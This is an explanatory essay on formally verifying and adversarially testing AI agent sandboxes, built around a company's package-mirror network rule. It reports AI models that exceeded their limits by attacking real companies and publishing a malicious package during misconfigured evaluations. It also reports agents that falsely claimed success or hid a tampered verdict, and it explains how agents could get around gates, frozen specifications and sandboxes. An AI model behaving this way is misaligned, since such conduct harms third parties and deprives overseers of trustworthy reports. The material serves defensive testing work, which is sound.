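The proof assumes nothing about how the AI behaves. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the AI appears as a method with no body. It can return any value of a fixed type called Action, which covers everything the framework lets an agent request. Dafny must prove the rest of the program safe for every such value, so the proof also holds for a smarter or more hostile model, which can only choose among the same values.

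The proof also needs two state machines, which describe the states a system can be in and the steps between them. The abstract machine describes safe behaviour at the boundary between the agent and the outside world, and the concrete machine models what the framework does. In both, an action a in state s produces an event e, such as a file read, and a new state s′. If the framework rejects an action, the event has no effect. The policy is a condition on each step, written Π(s, a, e, s′).

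The concrete machine refines the abstract one if three conditions hold:

- The starting states of the two machines correspond.
- Whenever the machines are in corresponding states and the concrete one takes a step, the abstract one can take a step with the same action, a corresponding event and a corresponding new state.
- If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

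Suppose the agent asks to read a file outside its workspace. The abstract machine allows only the event with no effect. If the concrete machine carried out the read, no abstract step would correspond to it, and the refinement proof would fail.

The theorem is that if the abstract machine obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, and the concrete machine refines it, then every step of every concrete run obeys the concrete policy. To prove this, we go through a concrete run from its start and match each step with an abstract step, which refinement guarantees exists. These abstract steps form an abstract run with the same actions. This abstract run obeys the abstract policy by assumption, so by the third condition, the concrete run obeys the concrete policy.

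This result is about a model of the framework. To apply it to a deployed system, Moon and Varshney assume "effect exclusivity", meaning that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the Action interface and appears in the model as an event. They also trust the policy, the correspondence between the two machines, Dafny and a small piece of code that passes the AI's choices to the verified program.

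The method was tested on PocketFlow, an agent framework whose interface has four kinds of action. The agent may read files only inside its workspace, call only the tools on a list and run for at most a fixed number of steps. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify each path that the pipeline checked through the agent's graph of nodes. Writing the specifications and proofs took more computation, with language models using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. A framework with a wider interface would need more proof cases.

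Moon and Varshney give three sources of failure in a deployed system: a refinement proof that fails, an effect that bypasses the modelled interface, and a property that does not capture the intended policy. Dafny detects only the failed proof.

### A failed proof

A failed proof does not give false assurance, because Dafny does not certify the program. The program may still be safe, since a proof can also fail because it lacks an annotation that Dafny needs or because the model of the framework contains a mistake.

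An owner who receives a successful proof still has to trust the verifier. Dafny relies on an SMT solver, as does the check on the mirror policy. Anyone can check a witness by putting its values into the formula, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with nothing to inspect. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports a formula that Z3 wrongly declares unsatisfiable in its default configuration. The formula asks for a set B that contains 0, has no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and whose union with itself has four members, so {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution.

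The mirror company's query does not involve the sizes of sets, so this bug would not affect it. An owner with more at stake can have the solver produce a certificate, which is a record of its proof that a small separate program can check. Philipp extended Z3 to do this and certified all 3,726 solver answers from verifying 20 Rust packages. The packages were his own, so the result does not show how much of other people's code the method could handle.

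### An effect that bypasses the model

A verifier cannot detect an effect that the model leaves out. If a plug-in opens a network connection directly, instead of requesting it through the Action interface, the model has no event for the connection. The policy still holds for every modelled event, so the proof remains valid.

Moon and Varshney exclude direct Python calls, kernel vulnerabilities and hardware faults from their theorem unless these pass through the verified interface. They cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that lets a program gain extra privileges. It existed for nearly a decade before researchers disclosed it in April 2026. During that time, a proof about an agent framework running on an affected kernel would have been correct but would not have covered an agent that exploited the flaw.

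The shell is a more ordinary exception for coding agents. If the permitted tools include a shell, the framework records a permitted call, but the command can then open files and network connections without further checks by the framework. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that an interface with a general shell gives a guarantee no stronger than the shell's own limits. The mirror company's agent needs a shell, so the sandbox underneath has to provide those limits. Moon and Varshney recommend using the framework and a sandbox together.

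Two earlier cases fit this pattern. In *SaltBench*, a file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package proxy. Formulas that covered only shell commands would have missed the first, and formulas that covered only direct connections would have missed the second. An owner can look for such omissions by listing every way the confined program can affect anything outside itself, including through the services it may call, and marking which ones the formulas represent. The verifier can't complete that list because it has only the model.

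The leak through the mirror's addresses has a different cause, a fault in the property. The model includes the agent's GET request, but the stated policy permits it.

### A property that is too weak

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a weak property. A program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification uses a condition, MaxCorrect, that accepts any output that is not negative. Given the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0, and the verifier accepts it.

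Vempaty and colleagues also show that a high rate of verified programs can mean little. They reproduced a published method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the model's answers to one set of programming problems. Of the accepted answers, 94.7% had no postcondition, the part of a specification that describes a correct result. Dafny had proved other things about these programs, such as that they finish. Vempaty and colleagues think the likely cause is the prompt, whose example also had no postcondition.

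In their own system, every proof must refer to a separately written specification, but 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) still failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. Some of these failures may have come from faulty tests or from the translation into Rust, so the figures are not an exact count of bad specifications.

Testing the specification itself gives more direct evidence. One method turns the postcondition into a program and checks that it accepts known correct outputs and rejects known wrong ones. Vempaty and colleagues took 1,316 programs that had been verified and had passed their tests. Only 535 also passed a set of checks that included this one. A program can therefore be correct even if the specification it was verified against is too weak or otherwise wrong.

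The mirror company can test its formula in the same way, using its examples of requests that must succeed or fail. A request for a package by name must succeed, and a request for an address that contains text from the work folder must fail. Both requests use GET to reach the mirror on port 443, so they have the same values in the original model, and no formula in those three variables can permit one and forbid the other. If somebody had thought of the second example, the company would have learned before running the solver that it needed a variable for the address.

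### Vacuous specifications

A specification is vacuous if it is true for a reason unrelated to the behaviour it is meant to restrict. "Every upload goes to an approved server" is vacuously true in a model that contains no uploads, and it would stay true even if the owner removed every server from the approved list.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the idea of vacuity to Beer and colleagues, who described in 2001 how a formula can pass because its "if" part never applies. Kupferman and Vardi later broadened the definition to cover formulas that hold but contain a part that has no effect on the outcome. Commercial verification tools now routinely check for vacuity.

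Contradictory assumptions also make a specification vacuous. Suppose the company adds background assumptions B to its formulas, such as the range of valid port numbers. The solver then looks for a request that satisfies

B ∧ W ∧ ¬I

If B contradicts itself, no request satisfies it, and the query is unsatisfiable whatever the policies permit. Swapping the two policies does not reveal the mistake, because the swapped query also contains B. Both queries are unsatisfiable, so the policies appear to agree perfectly. The owner can detect the contradiction by checking whether B alone is satisfiable.

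In a mathematical case from *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a formal version of a statement about Fresnel zeros contained assumptions that could not all hold, although its translation back into ordinary language had passed as faithful. The paper's system now replaces the conclusion of a theorem with an arbitrary one. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. Similarly, *KaPilot* (2026), a tool that writes specifications for Rust code, adds a requirement that can never hold and treats the specification as vacuous if the proof still succeeds.

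Small slips in logic can have the same effect. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code generation in the proof assistant Lean, lists 80 faulty reference specifications. One has "or" where it needs "and", which cancels the requirement to return the longest element. In another, missing parentheses let an empty answer pass. These specifications were the standard for judging other people's programs, so a program could satisfy them and still be wrong.

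### Three gates and a property that passed them

Moon and Varshney put each specification through three gates before the final verification.

The resolution gate requires Dafny to parse and type-check the specification within 30 seconds. The vacuity gate replaces the proof with one that has empty lemmas and assumes only that the data is well formed. Verification must then fail. If it passes, the specification requires nothing that needs a real proof. For the discrimination gate, a language model inserts a plausible error into the proof file, and verification must fail again. Both changes leave the main theorem as it was.

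Moon and Varshney then compared two ways of writing the property. In one, the language model saw a description of the interface and a template, but not the framework's code. In the other, it also saw the code. They call withholding the code an information barrier, meant to stop the model from writing a specification that merely describes what the code already does.

The results were similar for an agent that reads files. The model that had seen the code included a few details from it in its property, but the property still restricted the agent.

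The other agent retrieved documents, and was supposed to open only documents on an approved list. The template had no field for documents. It had one for tool calls and another for permitted tools, with the property that every recorded tool call uses a permitted tool:

for every t in tool_calls, t is in allowed_tools

Without the code, the model treated opening a document as a tool call, so the property's restriction on tool calls applied to documents. With the code, the model distinguished documents from tool calls and left the list of tool calls empty. The property was then true because there were no tool calls for it to restrict. The agent's document reads went unchecked, yet this version passed all three gates and Dafny verified it.

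The gates missed the problem because they tested the part of the proof that relates the two state machines. That part was sound, so removing its content or inserting an error made verification fail. None of the gates checked whether each safety property applied to anything. Moon and Varshney propose checking that every property applies to at least one case in a state the system can reach, but they have not built this check.

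This comparison shows that an author who knows the system well can still leave the important effect out of the specification. It involved two agents and four runs, so it does not show how often the failure occurs. The version written without the code was better, but a reviewer would have to know that "tool call" meant "document" to understand it.

### Planted defects and a permitted backdoor

Philipp tested the gates of a larger verification system by planting defects in it. AI agents wrote all the system's code, proofs and specifications, and a human reviewed only the specifications. The system then froze the specifications so that the agents writing the code could not change them. The system's main products are checkers, programs that decide whether a solver's certificate is valid.

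Philipp first told attacker agents to deceive the gates, but the models' safety training made them refuse or stop. One agent had already altered the code that prints the verdict, yet it stated in its final report that it had created nothing. The main experiment instead used a fixed catalogue of defects.

| Planted defect | Number planted | Accepted before repair | Accepted after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
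| False certificate for a formula that has a solution | 5 | 0 | not rerun |
| Mismatch between a program and the query sent to the solver | 39 | 0 | not rerun |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden instruction to skip part of a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that cannot fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Verdict altered in the code that prints it | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The 14 defects that got through did so because of weaknesses in the tools around the checkers. For example, the system stopped agents from changing a frozen specification with an editor, but not with a shell command. A tool that searched for skipped proofs read one line at a time, so it missed an instruction split across two lines. In one version of the altered verdict, the checker printed "VERIFIED" for a certificate it had rejected.

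After the repairs, the gates stopped every defect in the catalogue. Philipp wrote the repairs for those same defects, so this result does not show that the gates would stop new ones. The protective tools also run under the agents' own user account, so an agent could still disable them deliberately.

Philipp argued one more case in the catalogue from the specification, without building it. One checker's specification requires that if the checker accepts a certificate, the formula has no solution. A checker could meet this requirement and still copy its input to a hidden output. It could also reject valid certificates whenever a secret trigger is present, because the specification does not require it to accept any.

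Such a backdoor would pass every mechanical gate because it does not break the specification, skip a proof or tamper with the process, which are the things the gates check for. Philipp therefore leaves the case to specification review alone. A reviewer could rule out the secret trigger by requiring a further theorem that the checker accepts every valid certificate. Ruling out the hidden output would require a separate argument about what else the checker can emit.

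### Has the problem only moved?

A sceptical owner could object that the check has achieved little, because the company now has to worry about errors in its specification instead of errors in its policy. Philipp concedes much of this, writing, "Zero trust moves trust; it does not remove it."

Reviewing a specification instead of the code can still be worthwhile if the specification is easier to judge. In Philipp's system, the specifications and their Rust counterparts come to about 5,100 lines, while the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of proofs and Rust code, so a human reviews roughly one line for every 26 the agents wrote. One checker has 7,677 lines, and its core specification has 26.

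For a policy as short as the mirror company's, the specification is no shorter than the rule. The company still gains a second description of what it wants, ideally written by someone who started from the things to protect. The check then misses a policy gap within the model only if the specification permits the same behaviour.

The company also gains a statement that an owner can dispute, such as "only GET requests to the mirror". A list of 500 clean attempts doesn't provide one. If someone points out that addresses can carry data, the company can add a condition on addresses and rerun the check.

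The guarantee also holds however capable the agent becomes, as long as the agent acts only through the modelled interface. But a more capable agent may be better at finding what the specification left out.

A short specification can still be wrong. One of Philipp's specifications, which describes how part of a verifier behaves, went through six reviews, and four of them found it faulty. The software reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, the reviewer built a false proof, which the system validated and certified. Even published standards had errors, including a misplaced parenthesis in the definition of an arithmetic operation.

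The reviews may also be less independent than they seem, because nearly all of Philipp's agents used the same model and could have overlooked the same mistakes. Users also have to trust the parsers, as well as the specifications. No human read the parsers, which turn input files into the formulas the checkers work on. If a parser misreads a file, the checker can give a correct verdict on the wrong formula.

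## Testing whether the running sandbox enforces its policy

The mirror company's repaired rule permits only GET requests to the mirror, on port 443, for addresses on the approved list, and the solver finds no gap in it. But nobody has yet sent a request through the sandbox, so the owner does not know whether it would block an upload. Whether it would depends on the filter, the operating system and the way the agent's tools connect to them.

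### What only a test can show

A rule has no effect if nothing loads it. *SaltBench* gives an example from its own tooling. A comment in the program that scored some of the agents' proofs said that the program ran inside a sandbox. Someone searched the code and found the comment but nothing that set up a sandbox. The program had been running without restrictions. Trying one forbidden action from inside the program would have revealed this.

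The rules may also cover only some of the agent's tools. *SaltBench* tested its sandbox before each series of runs with a probe that tried to read credentials through the shell and through a program that it started. The sandbox blocked both reads, so the probe passed, but it did not try the agent's own file-reading tool, which ran outside the sandbox. A tester therefore has to try each forbidden action with every tool the agent has. After discovering the gap, *SaltBench* used the same list of 11 forbidden paths to generate both the sandbox's restrictions and 132 permission rules for the tools, so that the two would agree.

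Finally, the underlying sandbox software may not behave as its model predicts. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* compares a model of a sandbox with the real one. In the model, a sandbox that blocks writes to a file also blocks its deletion. But one of the 94 commands replayed against the real sandbox silently deleted a decoy file outside the workspace. A specification check based on the same assumption would have passed, even though the decoy could be deleted.

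The overall success rates did not reveal this error. The model predicted an attacker success rate of 7.7% on the full benchmark, and the rate in the real run was 7.6% on a smaller set. But five of the 94 commands had an effect, and none of these was among the five the model had predicted.

### Probes at every start

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, describes an agent system that tests its sandbox every time it starts. Before the first call to a model, the agent's process attempts four things that it should be unable to do:

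- write a file on the host computer;
- read a known file on the host;
- connect to an unauthorised address;
- reach the engine, a separate process that runs the agent's tools.

If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start. It logs the results either way, so an investigator can later check what state the sandbox was in on a given day.

These four probes cover only what the agent's process can do directly. In this design, the engine opens files and network connections on the agent's behalf after checking each request, and the probes would not reveal a fault in those checks. Fokou tests the checks separately by sending hostile tool calls straight to the engine, as if an attacker already controlled the model. The engine blocked 98.9% of 280 such calls in its default configuration. This method also doesn't depend on a model's willingness to attack.

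A test that attempts a forbidden connection will pass if the network is down, even if the sandbox doesn't enforce its policy. The tester can rule this out by also checking that a connection the policy permits succeeds.

### Test environments with an open route to the internet

In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that a misconfiguration had given their models internet access during tests in environments that the contractor Irregular provided. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, from six runs, that the company found when it reviewed past runs. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were connected.

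In four of the six runs, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target, a fictional company whose name matched a real website. It attacked the real company instead. In another run, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

According to OpenAI (2026), its models had also been told they had no internet access, and one broke into a real website with the same name as its fictional target. Meta's account is much shorter. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Willison (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation". The model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration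 and evidence* (2026) notes that Meta had not released a full incident report.

A simple probe would probably have exposed the open connection. Before the model starts, a script inside the environment requests a page from a server that the tester controls on the public internet, once by name and once by numeric address, and the tester checks whether either request arrived. That the probe would have worked is a judgement, not a finding by any of the companies. The judgement is fairly safe for the four runs against the real website, because Anthropic says their environment had direct internet access, but less certain for Meta, which has given few technical details. Anthropic also says that carefully validating all internet access paths beforehand would have helped to surface the problem sooner.

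The probe has an advantage over reading transcripts because it looks for the open connection itself, which was presumably there from the start of each affected run, rather than for misuse of it, which was rare. The contractor, Irregular, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Similarly, *SaltBench* reports that a search of 278 transcripts from one set of runs found no attempt to use the file-reading tool on a forbidden path, although the tool was unrestricted.

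The public statements do not make clear whether this was an enforcement gap or a policy gap. Anthropic mentions both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with its partner, and Irregular says realistic evaluations sometimes need controlled internet access. If the contractor's settings permitted the connection, the sandbox may have followed them correctly. The probe would have failed in either case, because its expected result is based on what the company wanted.

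Probing one environment once is not enough. Irregular traces the disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes three. A direct connection test would also have missed the route that OpenAI's agents took to Hugging Face, which went through the package proxy.

### Actions that must fail and actions that must succeed

A fuller test starts from the examples in the statement of intent. For the mirror company, a script could try the following actions inside the sandbox, using marker text in place of real secrets.

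| Action | Required result | Where the tester looks |
|---|---|---|
| Download an approved package | succeeds | The downloaded file matches the mirror's copy |
| Upload a marker file to the mirror | fails | The mirror's storage and cache contain no marker |
| Request an address that contains marker text | fails | The mirror's log contains no marker |
| Edit a file in the work folder | succeeds | The change is visible from outside the sandbox |
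| Read a decoy key outside the work folder, with each tool | fails | No tool returns the decoy's contents |
| Delete a decoy outside the work folder, on each disk volume | fails | The decoy is still there and unchanged |
| Contact a test server on the internet | fails | The server received nothing |

Including actions that must succeed keeps a broken sandbox from passing the test. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* describes a programming error that caused two kinds of request to fail every time. The system treated these failures as refusals, so it looked stricter when part of it had stopped working. A test of only forbidden actions would have counted the error as correct enforcement.

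Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, measured how much harmless work such restrictions prevent. They gave an agent 18 tasks that contained an attack and 12 harmless ones, and ran each twice. When a sandbox blocked the network, they observed no harm in any of the 36 attack runs. But the agent completed only 12 of the 24 harmless runs, because the other 12 required an upload.

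They then added a guard, which checks each action the agent proposes, and a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that sends the requests the guard approves. The agent now completed all 24 harmless runs, but four of the 36 attack runs delivered a secret to the approved service. The guard's rule checked a request's destination but not its contents.

Every component had followed its rules. A scorer that used the destination rule would have recorded no violation in those four runs. Singh and Srinivasa counted them as violations because their stated release policy allowed public results to go to the service but forbade sending the secret anywhere. The mirror company's scorer likewise has to check runs against the intended policy.

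Checking the contents can block harmless work too. In a later experiment, the mediator accepted only a few exact messages. It stopped both attacks but also rejected both harmless uploads, because the agent had written a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n. A version that accepted several ways of writing a line break allowed both harmless uploads and still stopped both attacks. The experiments were small and used one model and tasks written by the experimenters, so the counts do not predict how other systems would perform.

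### Judging by effects

An error message is weak evidence that a sandbox blocked an action. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, several faults in the test setup first looked like valid results. Some commands never reached the agent, the scoring program mistook words in the agent's prose for refusals, and a missing setting unrelated to the sandbox's rules produced the message "path not found". The absence of a warning can also mislead. Deleting the decoy file produced no warning, and only checking the file itself could show what had happened.

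The agent's own account is also unreliable. In Singh and Srinivasa's experiment, the agent claimed each time that it had published the report, even though the exact-message check had rejected its uploads.

Singh and Srinivasa therefore judged their runs without relying on the controls' logs or the agent's statements. They placed a fresh marker in each run's secret file and set up two local servers, one of them unauthorised, to record whatever they received. They also compared hashes of the workspace files from before and after each run. A hash is a short code that changes when a file's contents change. A run counted as harmful if the marker reached a server, if the unauthorised server received anything, or if a protected file changed.

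Even this scorer missed three disclosures in a study of 72 runs. In each, the agent had encoded the secret in base64, a common way of writing data as plain text. The experimenters found these disclosures later because they had kept the full contents of every request that arrived. A tester who keeps only the verdicts can't correct the scorer's mistakes afterwards.

Logs still help explain a result, but each part of the system can record only what it has access to. Singh and Srinivasa compare the guard with the sandbox, which acts when a tool tries to use a file or connection.

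| Action | Available to the guard | Available to the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The path the agent asked for | The file the path leads to |
| Write a file | The path the agent asked for | The permissions on that location |
| Send data to a service | The service's name and the data | The network destination |
| Run a shell command | The text of the command | The files and network the command can reach |

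The table lists what each part could log, though a particular product may record less. The differences matter when a path is an alias, a second name for a file. In the 72-run study, the guard alone allowed writes to protected files through an alias because the name looked harmless. The sandbox resolved the alias to the protected file and refused the writes. But the sandbox had no access to the contents of an upload, so its log could not show whether an approved request had carried a secret. The tester needs the guard's record or the data that arrived at the other end to find that out.

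### Running the same actions without the sandbox

If a forbidden action fails, the tester still has to find out whether the sandbox stopped it. The direct way is to repeat the action with the sandbox turned off. In Singh and Srinivasa's first study, only seven of 14 attack runs did harm when no control was active. The sandbox reduced that number to zero, but the other seven runs are not evidence that it worked, since they did no harm without it.

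*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* compared the outcomes of 88 commands with the sandbox on and off. With it off, 45 commands that it had refused went through, and no command that had gone through with it on failed. The other 43 had the same outcome either way, so crediting the sandbox with every failed command would have overstated its contribution.

The comparison is risky because the tester is removing the protection on purpose. The experimenter worked on a relocated copy, but two commands still reached the live system through a shared network folder and deleted a protected file. A check after each command detected the deletion, and the experimenter restored the file. A disposable machine with no connection to anything valuable is safer for this part of the test.

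### Planting known weaknesses

The script tests only actions that somebody thought of. A red team can look for others. To measure how well the team searches, the tester plants known weaknesses, called positive controls, in a copy of the sandbox and gives the copy to the team without revealing them. The tester then reports how many the team found and how many the scorer recorded.

Published collections can supply some of the weaknesses. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks in which a model tries to escape from a container, a common form of sandbox. Each task has a known weakness in the configuration, the container software or the operating system, and a reference solution, which is a script that exploits it. Running the script confirms that the weakness can be exploited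 and that the scorer detects a successful escape.

During development, models found four unintended ways out. Marchand and colleagues closed them and read the transcripts of successful escapes to check for more. A tester who plants weaknesses should do the same. If the team escapes by some other route, it has found a real problem in the test set-up, but the planted weakness should not count as found.

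The benchmark's weaknesses are all ways of breaking out of a container, so the mirror company also needs to include policy gaps among its controls. It can put the old network rule, which allowed any traffic to the mirror, into the test copy and have a script upload a marker file. If the scorer checks the upload against the installed rule, it will record no violation, and the company will learn that its scorer can't detect a policy gap.

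The scorer should also be tested on actions it should not count. *SaltBench* tested the program that searched its transcripts on three actions: a successful read of a forbidden path, a refused read of a forbidden path, and a read of a permitted path. The program counted only the first.

### An example with ten planted weaknesses

Suppose the company plants ten weaknesses in a test copy and the red team finds six.

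| Kind of weakness | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| File access | 4 | 4 |
| Starting other programs | 3 | 2 |
| Network access | 3 | 0 |

The total suggests a team of middling skill, but the team did well on files and found none of the three weaknesses planted in the network rules. Three is too few to be sure the team has a blind spot there, because a team with a 60% chance of finding each one would still miss all three about 6% of the time. The company should plant more network weaknesses before it relies on this team to test that part of the sandbox.

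The company also needs to know why the team missed four weaknesses. It can run a script that exploits each one and check whether the scorer records it. Suppose the scorer records three but does not record the fourth, an upload to the mirror. The team's search was at fault for the first three. The scorer would not have recorded the fourth even if the team had exploited it, so the company has to fix the scorer and run the test again.

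The same team then attacks the real sandbox and reports no weaknesses. If an unknown weakness were as easy to find as the average planted one, the team would have had a 40% chance of missing it. An owner who initially put the probability of such a weakness at 50% would now lower it to about 29%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only ten planted weaknesses. The 95% confidence interval for the team's success rate runs from about 26% to 88%, which would put the owner's revised probability anywhere from 11% to 42%.

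Real weaknesses may not resemble the planted ones. A tester can plant only known kinds of weakness, and a model's training data may include descriptions of the published ones. An unknown weakness may depend on a feature of the software that neither the tester nor the attacker has considered. The six discoveries provide almost no evidence about the team's chance of finding such a weakness.

Planted weaknesses also do not show how many real weaknesses remain. Dividing the number of real weaknesses found by the success rate on planted ones gives a sound estimate of the total only if both kinds are equally easy to find. For example, three real discoveries at a 60% success rate would imply five in total, with two still hidden. If the team finds no real weaknesses, the estimate is zero however poor the team is.

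Finding all ten would be better, but these limits would remain. The hidden test suites in *SaltBench* detected 44 of 44 planted faults, but the paper calls this "a ceiling, not a strength", because the same project wrote the faults and the tests together. The mirror company can reduce this problem by having someone outside the red team choose the weaknesses. A poor score is easier to interpret. If a team misses a well-known weakness that a script can exploit in the copy, it has probably missed others of that kind in the real sandbox.

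### What to record

A test result applies to one version of the sandbox with one set of settings, so the report should identify both. *SaltBench* pins the agent software to an exact version because using the "latest" version would change what the experiment tested whenever the vendor released an update. Its runs start only if every sandbox probe has passed for the current version of the script that controls them. The result can also depend on the machine's layout. The decoy deletion in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* depended on a second disk volume, so a test on a machine with only one volume would have missed it.

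Settings that look minor can change a result. In another experiment by Singh and Srinivasa, a language model judged suspicious requests and could write at most 256 tokens (pieces of text) per answer. It reached that limit before giving a verdict on 12 of 18 requests, and the system blocked those 12 because of the error. When Singh and Srinivasa replayed the requests with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model finished every answer, and its verdict was to block all 18. Someone who saw only the number of blocked requests in the first run could not have told which blocks came from errors and which from verdicts. Singh and Srinivasa left the 12 affected runs unscored and reported 68 valid runs out of 80.

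The report should give the attacker's budget and the number of attempts at each forbidden action, including attempts that never reached the sandbox. Marchand and colleagues found that models' success at escaping rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their token budget. A clean run with a small budget is therefore weak evidence that the sandbox would hold against an attacker with a much larger one. The company should give the red team the same budget for the planted weaknesses as for the real sandbox. Otherwise, the number of planted weaknesses found will not show how well the red team's test of the real sandbox detects weaknesses.

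Some of these details go out of date even if the owner changes nothing. Irregular notes that someone can register a real website under a fictional company's name after an evaluation has been built, and it plans to recheck its environments before each run. The mirror company's sandbox can likewise change when the mirror's administrator installs an update. The scripted actions run quickly, so the company can repeat them after every such change and before each new agent starts work, and keep the more expensive red team for larger changes.

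## Using the check and the test together

The mirror company can run both the specification check and the adversarial test on the same sandbox. The check passes if its query is unsatisfiable and fails if the solver returns a witness. An answer of "unknown" counts as neither. The test is clean if a scorer who judges by the intended policy records no violation.

| Check | Test | What the results support | What to do next |
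|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Clean | The written policy stays within the stated one for every modelled request, and this attacker found no violation within its budget | Record the versions, assumptions and budget, and rely on the sandbox within those limits |
| Passed | Violation | The running sandbox allows something the owner forbids, for a reason the check did not cover | Trace the fault to the software, the model or the stated policy, and repair it there |
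| Failed | Clean | The written policy permits something the stated policy forbids, and the test missed it | Repair the rule and find out why the test missed the gap |
| Failed | Violation | The written policy has a gap, and the sandbox allows at least one forbidden action, which may or may not use that gap | Repair the rule, rerun the check and repeat the attack |

### The mirror company in all four positions

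The company starts with a failed check and a clean test. For its original rule, the solver returns a PUT request as a witness, while the red team recorded no violation in 500 attempts. Once the owner confirms that the company forbids uploads, the witness proves that the rule does not match the intended policy, and another 500 attempts would waste money.

Before repairing the rule, a tester uploads a marker file to the mirror, and it arrives. The check has now failed and the test has found a violation, both because of the faulty network rule. A failed check and a violation can also have different causes. If the tester had instead deleted a decoy file on a second disk volume, repairing the network rule would not have fixed the fault that allowed the deletion.

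The company narrows the rule to GET requests for approved addresses, and the check passes. The tester repeats the upload. Suppose the marker arrives again, and an engineer discovers that the filter inspects only the first request on each connection. The test script had downloaded a package and then sent the upload over the same connection. The rule is right, but the filter needs fixing.

After that repair, the upload fails, the other scripted actions give the required results, and a new red-team campaign finds nothing. The check has passed and the test is clean, which is the best of the four positions. A fault can still remain if it lies outside the model and the team missed it. For example, the agent might hide data in the headers of an approved download. The formulas do not represent those headers, and the team may not have tried this.

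### Turning a witness into a test

The formulas don't specify a file, an address or a tool for sending the request, so the tester adds these to try the PUT witness on the running sandbox. The tester also decides where to look for the effect.

The solver can supply more than one test. If the tester adds the condition that the method is not PUT and repeats the query, the solver returns another forbidden method. With nine methods, of which the company allows only GET, eight queries give eight forbidden methods to try, and a ninth finds no more. Witnesses can also reveal boundary cases that testers overlook. In an example from Google, an engineer assumes that every request uses a port above 1024 or no higher than 80, and the verifier returns port 81 as a counterexample. A tester could add ports 80, 1024 and 1025 to see whether the running filter puts the boundaries in the same places.

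The tester should send the request both before and after the repair. If it succeeds beforehand, the gap is usable, and the company can check whether its scorer records the violation. If it fails beforehand, something other than the rule may have stopped it, such as the mirror's own settings refusing uploads. In that case, the policy gap is still there, and the company depends on a setting that the mirror's administrator could change. The formulas may also misdescribe the rule, which the tester can find out by comparing the witness with the configuration.

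### Tracing a violation to its cause

When a test finds a violation after the check has passed, the tester can locate the fault by taking the recorded action through these steps:

1. Ask the owner whether the action is really forbidden. If it isn't, correct the scorer or the statement of intent.
2. Read the configuration. If it forbids the action, this is an enforcement gap, and the software needs repair.
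3. If the configuration permits the action, write the action in the model's variables. If that is impossible, or if a harmless action has exactly the same values, the model is missing something.
4. Otherwise, put the values into the two formulas. If the formula for the written policy forbids the action, somebody translated the configuration wrongly. If both formulas permit it, the stated policy is too weak.

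If the written policy's formula permits an action that the intended policy's formula forbids, the solver should have returned a witness. If it didn't, somebody most likely ran the check on an older configuration, though a solver error is also possible.

| Violation at the mirror company | What the tester finds | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| An upload over a connection already in use | The configuration forbids it | The filter |
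| Stolen text in the header of an approved download | The formulas cannot distinguish it from a harmless download | The model, by adding headers |
| An upload permitted by a rule in a second settings file | The configuration permits it, but the formula for the written policy does not | The translation, by including the second file |
| Stolen text typed into the mirror's search page, which somebody had put on the approved list | Both formulas permit it | The stated policy, by removing the search page |

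For the last three, the company then reruns the check. It should fail, because the corrected formulas must classify the recorded violation as a request that the rule permits and the intended policy forbids. If the check still passes, the correction has not captured what went wrong. Once the check fails for the right reason, the company also repairs the rule.

Two organisations made repairs of this kind in 2026. AISI had given agents internet access, and some used it against real people, so a filter that enforced the same permissions more strictly would not have helped. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations before resuming most of them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted actions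 by a model built for long tasks. They appeared when staff used the model, and the company's existing evaluations had not captured them. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures and then restored limited access.

### Where testers find faults in verified software

Research on verified software suggests where to look after a check has passed. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three systems whose developers had used machine-checked proofs to verify properties of their code. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications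 and two in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, although such bugs are common in unverified systems.

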